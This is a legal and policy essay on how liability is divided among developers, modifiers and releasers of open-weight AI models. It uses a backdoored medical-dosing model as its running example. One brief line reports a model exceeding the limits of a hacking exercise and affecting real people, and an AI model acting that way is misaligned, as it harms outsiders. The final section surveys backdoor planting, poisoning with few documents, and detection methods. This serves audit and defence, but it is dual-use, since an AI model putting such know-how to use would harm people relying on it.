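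The rule applies only when a different company changes the model on its own behalf. Anything the original developer does to its model after the first large training run counts as part of the same model. When a customer supplies the data and the developer fine-tunes the model on its own computers, control over the weights may help decide which of them is the modifier.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must document a smaller modification. The law firm infers that the original developer remains responsible, except perhaps when the modifier markets its version under its own name. But the Act does not require a modifier to tell the developer what it changed, so Orrick advises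 developers to put reporting duties, audit rights and indemnities into their licences. A developer that publishes its weights can hardly audit everyone who downloads them, and extra licence conditions could disqualify it from the Act's open-source exemptions.

The guidelines also don't specify whether successive changes count together toward the threshold. A modifier that runs ten rounds of fine-tuning, each using 4% of the original computation, stays below the threshold each time but uses 40% in total. Orrick recommends keeping a running total.

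The Commission first considered a much lower threshold. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the Commission's AI Office proposed in 2025 that a modifier be presumed a provider if it used more than a third of 10²² operations. C's fine-tune would still have been below that threshold by a factor of about three.

The one-third rule and its fallback figures were unchanged in April 2026, though the AI Act Service Desk warned that the approach could change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the computation thresholds among the Commission's priorities for the year. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the systemic-risk threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. If the Commission raises that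 threshold from 10²⁵, the fallback figure for modifiers of the most powerful models will rise with it.

### California's lines

California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have assigned responsibility for a modified model based on the computation and money used to modify it. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned such a model would have become the developer of the new version only if it used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would have remained responsible for that version. This rule was clear for small modifications, but it would have required developers to guard against disasters from versions made by strangers.

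SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, took effect in January 2026 and has no separate rule for modifiers. It covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model, so A's model would exceed that threshold if A added 6×10²⁵ operations of further training to the original 5×10²⁵. But SB 53, like New York's RAISE Act, defines a frontier developer by the computation the company itself has used or intends to use, so C would not become a frontier developer by adding 10²¹ operations to somebody else's frontier model.

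### Computation as a measure of risk

The European Commission calls computation "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but considers it the most suitable measure at present. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and it combines model size and the amount of data in a single figure. Testing the abilities of thousands of modified models would take far more work.

A fixed computation threshold also becomes outdated. As algorithms improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model, so a model can stay below the threshold even if an equally capable one would once have exceeded it. Growing budgets, meanwhile, push more models over the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the EU's systemic-risk threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust that threshold to account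 for better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

The Commission's one-third rule handles these changes better, because the modifier's threshold scales with the computation used to train the original model. But if the original developer does not disclose that figure, the modifier has to estimate it. A modifier whose estimate was double the true figure could use up to two thirds of that figure and still think it had no duties.

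A more basic problem is that the one-third rule measures the computation used in a modification, but the danger depends on how the modification changes the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* cites research on techniques for improving a finished model, such as training it to use a search engine or linking it to programs that let it act as an agent. Most of them raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in the original training computation would have, and many raised scores more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. A modifier can thus make a model much more capable with a small fraction of the computation that would trigger any duty.

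The amount of computation is an even weaker indicator of latent hazards. With the same 10²¹ operations, C could have erased the backdoor, left it alone or made it easier to trigger. The one-third rule reasonably spares small companies from paperwork, but it does not reliably identify who created a danger.

### Regulating the modifier, the developer or neither

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, by Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares three policies. One would have governments regulate modifiers directly, for instance by requiring them to test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. Ideally, these duties would apply only to modifiers likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

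Requiring the original developer to limit what others can change would put the burden on a few well-funded companies, but it could not cover every modification and might lead developers to forbid too much. If the developer's safeguards failed, the regulator might have no power over the modifier. The remaining option is to add no regulation, and instead either clarify how liability law applies to modifiers or publish voluntary guidance.

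Williams, Schuett and Anderljung recommend voluntary guidance, and some duties to reduce modification risks whenever governments regulate original developers. They would add targeted duties for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They acknowledge that verifiable cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

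Their proposals mainly concern dangers that a modification creates or increases. When the hazard came from the developer, direct duties on the modifier are harder to justify, because the modifier may lack the information to find it. A duty on the developer to pass on what it knows, like the one in Article 25, would be more useful.

### The Product Liability Directive

The Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability, so a modifier far below the one-third line can still owe compensation. The main EU liability rules are in the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024). It expressly treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. It covers products that first reach the EU market on or after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones.

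Victims can claim for death, personal injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Financial loss alone does not qualify, so an author whose pirated books were included in a training dataset would have to rely on copyright law.

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

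The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A dose ten times too high looks like an obvious malfunction, so the patient, D, might not need to find the backdoor in the weights.

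A court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A modifier that breached the AI Act's safety requirements for its system could therefore find it harder to deny that the system was defective. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

#### Manufacturer's control

The directive divides responsibility between developer and modifier largely according to "manufacturer's control". A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries it out, authorises it or consents to it. A manufacturer also has control while it can supply software updates. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer.

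If product safety law sets a threshold for a substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, alter an existing one or raise the level of risk. C's fine-tuning could meet both conditions. Awkwardly, though, C's work would be less likely to count as a substantial modification if A had carefully considered medical fine-tuning in its risk assessment than if A had never thought about it.

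A's open licence allows anyone to modify the model, which looks like authorisation. If it is, C's change would be within A's control and outside Article 8(2), but a court might require more than a general permission. C would probably be a manufacturer in either case, because the directive also gives that status to anyone who develops a product or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on it. On this reading, C makes a hospital assistant and is liable if A's model, a component it chose to build in, is defective.

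Article 8(2) does not relieve the original developer of liability. A could defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the model, but a latent hazard was there from the start. If A and C are both liable, they are jointly and severally liable. The directive therefore adds a defendant, whereas Article 25 of the AI Act replaces one provider with another.

The company that pays D may have no right to recover a share from the other. A manufacturer can agree by contract to give up any claim against the supplier of a software component it uses, if the supplier was a small enterprise when it marketed the component. Under such a contract, C could bear the whole cost of A's backdoor. No contract, including A's licence, can reduce what D may claim.

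#### Undiscoverable defects and time limits

Both companies could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so A would not succeed merely by showing that its own tests had missed the backdoor. Member states may keep existing laws that deny companies this defence and may introduce new ones for specific categories of products, so D's chances could depend on the country.

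D has three years to sue after learning, or having reason to learn, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. Claims normally expire ten years after the product first reached the market. For a substantially modified product, the ten years run from when the modified version became available. If A published its model in 2027 and C supplied a substantially modified version in 2033, claims over A's original would expire in 2037 and claims over C's version in 2043. After an injury in 2040, D could probably sue only C, even though the fault came from A.

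The limit rises to 25 years if the victim could not sue in time because the injury was slow to appear. Kidney damage that developed over many years might qualify. A backdoor that went unnoticed for eleven years and then caused an immediate injury would not, because the directive makes this exception only for latent injuries.

### An unaffected part of a neural network

Article 11(1)(g) gives a modifier under Article 8(2) its own defence if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. If a workshop fits a new motor to an old lathe and a cracked guard then injures someone, the workshop can argue that the new motor did not affect the guard. It is much less clear which part of a neural network C could identify as unaffected by its modification.

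Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight slightly, so C might be unable to show that any part of the network was untouched. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional numbers. Suppose one layer uses a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, W, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can add two thin grids, P and Q, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. For an input x, the layer's output then changes from Wx to Wx + PQx.

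C could prove that W was identical to the grid in A's file. But the next layer receives the sum of both terms, so even weights that nobody changed now work on altered inputs, and it would be hard to say that C's modification did not affect those weights.

A court could instead define a part by what the model does. C could test A's original model alongside its own version. If both gave the same wrong dose whenever the product code appeared, C could argue that its training had not affected this behaviour. D would reply that a "part of the product" means a component, and that a response to certain questions is not a component. If the code triggered the wrong dose more often in C's version than in A's, the defence would probably fail on either definition.

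C must prove this defence, so the uncertainty favours D. It is also doubtful whether C could use the defence at all, because ordinary manufacturers do not have it. C both modified A's model and sold the result as its own product, and courts will have to decide which of these facts matters more.

### Company C and the clinic

Suppose the clinic is in the EU, both companies supplied their models after 9 December 2026, and the training runs were the ones in the worked example. C used far too little computation to become the provider of a general-purpose model. A remains the provider, and because it used more than 10²⁵ operations, it has the additional duties for models with systemic risk.

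From August 2028, C would probably also have to meet the rules for high-risk systems, since software that recommends doses is likely to be a medical device. C would then need information that only A has. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on information and technical access. It exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A would therefore have to make such an agreement with C, though it is hard to see how a developer could make one with everyone who downloads its weights.

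None of these duties would compensate D, who would sue under the Product Liability Directive. D would have an easier claim against C, which supplied the version that gave the wrong dose. D could also sue A, unless A's free release falls under the directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software. C's best defence would be to prove that nobody could have discovered the backdoor when C supplied the model. A could try to prove the same about the time of its own release.

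If the clinic were in California, D would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability. Under AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. C could still argue that its fine-tuning did not cause the injury, or that A should bear part of the blame. AB 316 does not settle how the two companies should share the loss.

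In the other version of the story, B bought A's business and left the weights unchanged, so a rule about modifiers would not apply to B. In the EU, D might not need such a rule, because B supplies the model under the brand it bought and a court could decide that B presents itself as the manufacturer. B would then be strictly liable under the Product Liability Directive for a backdoor that it neither created nor altered, and D would not have to prove that B was A's legal successor.

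## The view that open release should end the releaser's liability

Supporters of this view argue that company A's liability should end when it publishes its weights free of charge, because A earns nothing from the hospital assistant that company C builds with them and cannot supervise the clinic that uses the assistant. The injured patient, D, could then sue C but not A. Some supporters would protect every releaser (a developer that publishes its weights), while others would protect only those that publish outside a business.

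### The case for protecting releasers

Product liability works partly as insurance. In the classic theory, which Wagner (2024) describes in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, the manufacturer insures itself against accidents and recovers the cost through its prices. A free download has no price, so Weil's answer to worries about innovation, that developers can charge more to cover the harm, doesn't help a releaser with no other income. If A expects $5 million of claims and no revenue from a model, its safest choice is not to publish, even if hospitals would gain far more than $5 million from using it.

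Supporters also point to benefits for other developers. Eiras and colleagues argue that open weights probably let more people do frontier research and spare them the cost of retraining, according to *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024). Meta, which supported their paper, has an interest in the argument because it publishes weights itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that open weights also make it easier for outside researchers to find flaws. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out that someone who modifies a model may be better able to find and reduce the risks of their changes if they hold the weights than if they fine-tune through the developer's online service.

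The argument that bears most directly on liability is that a developer has no practical way to monitor or stop misuse after publication. Some policy analysts have argued against liability for this reason, according to *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which otherwise wants tougher rules, also offers some support. In *Product Liability Directive*, it complains that the EU directive fails to protect people from harm, but welcomes the exemption for free software because it lets developers contribute without worrying about liability.

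Many experts now judge an open release by its "marginal" risk, meaning the danger it adds to that from closed models and other technologies. If users could get the same dangerous instructions from a dozen other models, A's release would add little danger. This reasoning doesn't excuse the backdoor in the running example, which exists only in A's weights and in versions made from them.

### What a licence can disclaim

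Open licences such as Apache 2.0 typically supply the files "as is" and exclude the releaser's liability as far as the law allows. Anyone who uses the weights under such a licence accepts these terms, which may prevent them from suing the releaser. But a contract generally cannot take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. The EU's Product Liability Directive confirms this for product claims and also bars national laws from capping what a company owes.

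The disclaimer can still determine who finally bears the loss. If C compensates D and then asks A for a share, A will point to the licence. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, expected AI companies to ask the businesses that use their models to waive this right to reimbursement. Since the Directive's rule on waivers covers only small suppliers, a large releaser would have to rely on national law. Where the disclaimer works, it moves the cost of A's mistake to C, which may be a much smaller company.

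### Free software in the Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. According to its preamble, lawmakers wanted to avoid hampering innovation or research. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the software's author, is liable for defects in the software. Even with the exemption, D could therefore still sue C, because C supplied the clinic commercially.

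Wagner stresses that the exemption protects a group of people, such as enthusiasts who write code in their spare time, rather than a type of software. A company that sells a package containing open-source code is liable for that code too. Wagner doubts that the exemption was needed, since the Directive mainly covers commercial supply.

Published weights may not qualify as open-source software. The preamble describes software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone can use, modify and redistribute. Weights are not source code, and A kept its training data and tools. A could reply that the weights are what people need to alter the model. Models released under restrictive licences are harder to defend as open source. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, applies the term "open washing" to models such as Meta's LLaMA, which it says are presented as open although their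 licences restrict use.

The meaning of "commercial activity" matters more for most companies. Suppose A publishes its weights to attract customers to a paid service that runs the same model. A would argue that the preamble mentions software supplied for a price or personal data, and that downloading its weights requires neither. The preamble also says that uploading software to an open repository is not in itself commercial. D would answer that the Directive covers products supplied "free of charge" in the course of business, and that the preamble's examples include products supplied in a sponsoring campaign. D has the better argument, because free weights that advertise a paid service resemble a promotional sample.

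A university that sells nothing would probably be exempt, since the preamble presumes that non-profit organisations supply free software outside business. It is less clear whether a company laboratory would be exempt if it published a research model it neither sells nor hosts. If it made users register and used their details for marketing, the preamble would treat the supply as commercial. Taylor Wessing's *OSS and liability in light of the new Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's comment on the draft Directive, identified this uncertainty, and the final text did not remove it.

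### Lighter duties under the AI Act

The AI Act also favours open models, though it deals with regulatory duties rather than compensation. According to the European Commission, the provider of a qualifying model need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model or appoint an EU representative if it is based elsewhere. To qualify, the model must not be monetised, its licence must allow anyone to use, modify and distribute it, and the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. Every provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, which is why inno3 calls the Act's exclusion for open AI largely formal.

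A model with systemic risk loses the exemption. A's model is above the Act's computation threshold, so it would not qualify unless A persuaded the Commission that it posed no such risk. This limit helps C because the documentation for companies that build on a model covers where the training data came from and how the developer selected it, which C needs to look for a latent hazard. Releasers of smaller models can withhold this information.

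inno3 also warns that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive can treat the same release differently. A university that published a model as large as A's would lose the exemption in the Act but could keep the one in the Directive.

### Sound components in US law

In the United States, a releaser can invoke the component-supplier doctrine, which the court applied to Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. AI Laws, a legal blog, traces the doctrine to the Third Restatement. The supplier of a sound component is liable only if it took a substantial part in building the component into a product and its involvement made the product defective. For example, the maker of a good valve is not liable when another company installs it in a badly designed boiler.

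The doctrine would protect A from a claim over a new fault introduced by C's fine-tuning, but not from one over the backdoor, because A's component was already defective when C downloaded it. The doctrine therefore helps releasers least when the hazard is latent.

A releaser can also lose protection by working closely with the company that uses its model. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* reports that the court in *Garcia* relied on Google's alleged help with the design and infrastructure of Character.AI's app. The claimant's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called Google's potential liability for supplying digital infrastructure "historic", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The court would not have counted technology that Google had merely made public. A would therefore probably not lose protection just by publishing weights, but it might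 by helping C adapt them and running the result on its own computers.

### Whether an open licence authorises fine-tuning

Releasers particularly fear having to pay for strangers' changes. Under the Product Liability Directive, a change is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. If an open licence counts as authorisation or consent, A can no longer defend itself by proving that a defect first arose when C substantially modified the model.

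The wording favours D. A licence that permits modification is an authorisation in the ordinary sense, and the Directive specifies that even a substantial modification can be within the manufacturer's control. A also published its model in large part so that people would fine-tune it.

A's best reply comes from the preamble, under which a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) repeats that consent requires more than this. But the passage concerns components and connected services, not modifications, and an open licence gives permission for changes rather than merely failing to prohibit them.

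The purpose of the Directive supports A more strongly. Wagner reads the Directive as placing liability on whoever controls a risk, and sums up the principle as "No control, no liability". A gave everyone the same permission and did not know that C existed, so it had no real control over C's training. In the preamble's much more specific example of consent, the maker of a smart appliance agrees that another company may supply software updates for it. On this reasoning, a general licence should not count as authorisation, but A's approval of C's particular version should.

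No court could have settled the question yet, because the Directive covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A releaser who forbids modification in the meantime would lose the exemptions, because software that nobody may modify is not open source.

The Directive also treats the ability to supply updates as control, which creates a similar doubt. A can publish a corrected model but cannot install it on C's computers. Under the preamble, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing security update if the product's owner failed to install it, so publishing the correction would probably protect A from that claim. Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform objected to the whole idea of "control", telling Bertuzzi that it does not account for how software continues to develop and how much its features depend on use.

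### The case against a shield

Opponents reply that A chose to give up control. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) explains that publishing weights is irreversible and that malicious users can easily ignore restrictions on use. A developer that finds a hazard in a closed model can patch or withdraw the model, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), but nobody can update every published copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a releaser cannot monitor how people use its model, which makes harm harder to prevent and remedy. On this view, A's inability to supervise C is a reason to demand more care from A before it publishes.

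With a liability shield for releasers, the only person left to sue might also be someone nobody can identify. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* considers a terrorist who starts a pandemic with guidance from a retuned version of an open model. Under the EU rules then proposed, the unknown person who retuned and published that version would probably have been liable, and the original developer would not. The paper argues that this is no longer reasonable now that people can easily retune very large models in dangerous ways. Fernandez (2023), in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, wanted liability rules to cover open-source AI, whether commercial or not.

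Whether releasers remain liable matters more now that open models have improved. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI found its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

Most of this debate concerns deliberate misuse, where the person who retunes the model bears much of the blame. A latent hazard is different because C and the clinic may have used the model just as A intended. The complaint about strangers' changes is a good reason to protect A from faults C introduces, but not from faults in the model A published. The argument about price does apply to latent hazards. It is convincing for a university, but much less so for a company that earns money from the customers its free model attracts.

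### Care before publication and warnings afterwards

A compromise would require A to take reasonable care before publication and would end its duty there if its testing and documentation were adequate. This fits the point in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that every step before release matters more because release is irreversible. Ramakrishnan reaches a similar position by preferring negligence to strict liability. Negligence takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer, and free weights produce many such benefits. The drawback is that victims such as D would get nothing from A if A had tested carefully but missed the backdoor.

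Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would instead divide liability by cause. If the unmodified model produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases, the original developer is liable. If only the modified version does so, the modifier is liable, and if both contributed, both may be liable. This comparison could miss a backdoor. A's model could answer a thousand ordinary questions about doses correctly, so a fair comparison would have to include the product code that triggers the backdoor.

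Hacker and Holweg also argue that national law can impose duties on developers after release. They cite a 2013 German ruling on Google's autocomplete, which held that Google had to act once it knew that a suggested search term was defamatory. By analogy, if A learned of the backdoor, it would have to publish a warning and replace the file. This duty would require little effort from A and would give C a chance to protect its customers, so there is a good case for keeping it even if the law otherwise ended A's liability at publication.

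### D's claim against A

Suppose the clinic is in the EU, the Directive covers both versions of the model, and A also sells access to its own version. A's publication would then probably be commercial, and D could claim the full sum from either A or C, unless they proved that nobody could have discovered the backdoor. Whether the licence authorised C's fine-tuning would hardly matter, because the backdoor was in the weights that A published. It would matter if C's training had made the backdoor easier to trigger and A argued that this extra danger arose after publication.

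If A were a university, D would have to bring any claim under the Directive against C, and the licence might prevent C from recovering anything from A. D could still sue A for negligence, since the exemption removes only claims under the Directive.

Both defendants could also argue that a wrong dose is information, not a defective product. In the *Krone* case of 2021, the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful health advice in a newspaper. Wagner would treat a phone app that gives bad advice about edible mushrooms the same way. The European Law Institute distinguishes information that software displays from information that it generates. In one of its examples, an AI system writes a recipe for a skin poultice with an application time of eight hours instead of eight minutes, and the company behind it can be liable. D's wrong dose closely resembles that example,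 but only the Court of Justice can settle the disagreement.

In the United States, D would have to prove either that A distributed the free weights commercially or that A was careless in filtering its training data or testing the model. If the law ended A's liability at publication, D would lose both claims, and D's compensation would depend largely on C, a small firm that had no part in creating the backdoor.

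## Whether a buyer can find the hazard before the purchase

A defence for careful buyers makes sense only if careful investigation finds faults. If company B could test company A's model for months and never find the backdoor, a legal duty to test would cost B money without protecting the patient, D. Researchers have planted hidden faults in many models to see who can find them. In these tests, whether investigators found a fault depended mainly on how often it appeared in the model's behaviour and how much of the model they could inspect.

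### Backdoors that no practical test can find

The most discouraging result is a proof in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) that a firm training a model can hide a backdoor from any test that finishes in a realistic time. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The classifier is accurate on every sample the bank tries, but a small change to an application, such as different last digits in the amount requested, triggers the backdoor and turns a refusal into an approval.

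How the firm hides the backdoor depends on what the bank can see. If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the firm can use a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Only an application with a valid signature triggers the backdoor. Without the key, the bank has no practical way to find even one application that the classifier would decide differently if it had no backdoor. This method works for any classifier.

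Even with the weights and the training data, the bank may not be able to detect tampering. For two fairly simple kinds of model (random Fourier features and neural networks with one hidden layer), the firm can use the right data and the prescribed training method, tamper only with the random numbers the method needs, and produce a model that the bank cannot tell from a clean one.

These proofs assume that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a realistic time. The signature backdoor needs signatures that nobody can forge. The others rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and patterns hidden in random data. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, though modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions.

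Goldwasser and colleagues also looked for ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. The bank could add random noise to each application before classifying it, but it would need to know roughly how large the triggering change is, and heavy noise makes the classifier useless. Further training may not help, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

The theory is of limited use to someone buying a modern chatbot, because the result for a buyer who holds the weights covers only those simple models, and every version of the proof assumes a dishonest developer. In the running example, A is honest and an outsider planted the false pages. Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) shows that such an outsider is in a much weaker position. A model that learns from planted examples when to misbehave has learned to recognise the trigger, and anyone with as many labelled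 examples could repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. If the trigger's rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and defeated the defender.

This is of limited help to B before the purchase, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and B doesn't yet know that a trigger exists. Kaneko points out that such examples come from red-teaming or from investigating an incident, and that reconstructing a trigger is a different task from detecting that there is one. The finding is most useful after an accident, when engineers have some wrong doses to examine and want to know which other inputs produce them.

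### A few hundred pages among billions

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of every size tested. Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government research body) and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly, training models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. If each planted document ran to 1,500 tokens, the 250 would make up about one and a half parts in a million of the largest data set.

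Several hundred is a realistic number of false pages for A's training data, because the number of documents needed hardly grew with model size over the range that Souly and colleagues tested. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. However, their main experiments used a simple backdoor whose trigger only made the model produce gibberish, and their largest model was far smaller than A's, which has 500 billion weights.

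Planted documents are very hard to find by reading. Suppose a model's training data consists of 10 billion documents, 300 of them planted with wrong drug doses, and the buyer's experts read a million chosen at random. The chance that their sample includes at least one planted document is about 3%, and the experts would still have to recognise it. A computer search for documents whose drug doses contradict a standard reference would do far better, but the buyer would first have to think of checking drug doses.

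### What access is worth to an auditor

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether human investigators could find a model's hidden objective. Researchers at Anthropic trained the model to give whatever answers would score highly with the automated graders used in training, even where the graders were wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it by searching the data, analysing the model's internal activity and testing its behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find it.

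Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. The hidden objective was also easier to find than A's backdoor would be, because it affected many ordinary answers. Still, the result is a good reason for B to insist on access to both the weights and the training data before it pays. A customer who tries a model over the internet has only the access that the unsuccessful team had.

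Newer tools may make the training data less important. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of models that translate the internal activity of a third into plain English. One model turns the activity, a long list of numbers, into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions. When AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, those with this tool did better than those without it, and they could succeed without the training data.

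The tool needs the weights because an outsider cannot read a model's internal activity through an online service. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. They have published versions of the tool for popular open models. In the example, if A publishes its weights, company C could use such a tool even if nobody at A answered its questions.

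### Scanning for backdoors

Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or what the backdoor does. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) when the backdoor always produced the same output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well when the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which takes many forms, and reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six such models. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and it was tested only on models with up to 14 billion weights.

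Thirteen clean models are too few to measure false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates the problem with a scan of the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. In a run of 50 suspect models, the scan caught every one that had a backdoor. But the original version also flagged two of six clean models, only because those two had been fine-tuned in smaller steps than the rest. A correction removed both false alarms, but for one family of models the threshold between clean and suspect is still based on a single clean model.

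This kind of scan suits C's version better than A's, because it needs an earlier copy of the model to compare against and A's backdoor was there from the original training. The false alarms also give a buyer reason to ask how the seller trained the model, since a scanner can flag an unusual training method as a fault.

Without the weights, a buyer can only send inputs and study the answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested two ways of searching for triggers on six fine-tuned models. Feeding each answer back to the model as its next input found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, while repeating the same prompt found one in 0.83%. If every round had an independent 2.16% chance, 100 rounds would find a trigger about 89% of the time. But neither method found a trigger in one of the six models, and more rounds might not have helped. Feeding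 answers back also raised a false alarm in 0.17% of rounds on clean models, so 100 rounds would wrongly flag about one clean model in six.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes probes, simple formulas used to detect signs in a model's internal activity that it is about to misbehave. In controlled experiments, they distinguished dangerous moments from normal ones almost perfectly. Such a probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, so it would be more useful to B as a monitor after the purchase than as a test before it.

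### What a clean result proves

Soil sampling gives a buyer of land a fairly definite answer. If consultants sample every 10 metres in a square grid, any round patch of arsenic with a radius of more than about 7 metres must contain at least one sampling point. A clean result therefore rules out patches of that size, at the depth and for the substances tested. On the 27 acres that Ashley bought in Charleston, this grid would take about 1,100 samples.

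A land buyer can check for arsenic by sampling the soil on a grid, but nobody can test a model this way on everything a user might type. If the trigger for a wrong dose could be any code of eight letters and digits, there would be about 2.8 trillion codes to try, which would take about 90 years at a thousand a second. Arsenic also tends to spread into the surrounding soil, so a sample that narrowly misses the worst patch may still detect it. With a model, a product code that differs from the trigger by one character may get the correct dose, leaving the tester no sign of the fault.

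Ordinary tests give assurance about faults that appear often. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 that year, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, ten runs would miss the problem only about 10% of the time. If a fault never appears in 10,000 random tests, B can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the same kind. But none of A's tests contained the product code, so more tests of the same kind would have given no evidence of how the model responds to it.

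The value of a clean report also depends on how common faults are in the first place. Take 1,000 models for sale and suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of them have a backdoor. A scan flags 80% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones. It therefore catches 40 faulty models and misses 10, and it flags 95 of the 950 sound models and passes 855. In all, 865 models get a clean report and 10 of those have a backdoor, or about 1.2%. In general, if p is the share of models with a fault, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

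chance of a fault after a clean report = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

A clean scan cuts B's risk of buying a model with a backdoor from 5% to 1.2%, which makes the scan well worth doing. Only 40 of the 135 flagged models (30%) have a backdoor, so if the scan flags the model, B should investigate further before abandoning the purchase.

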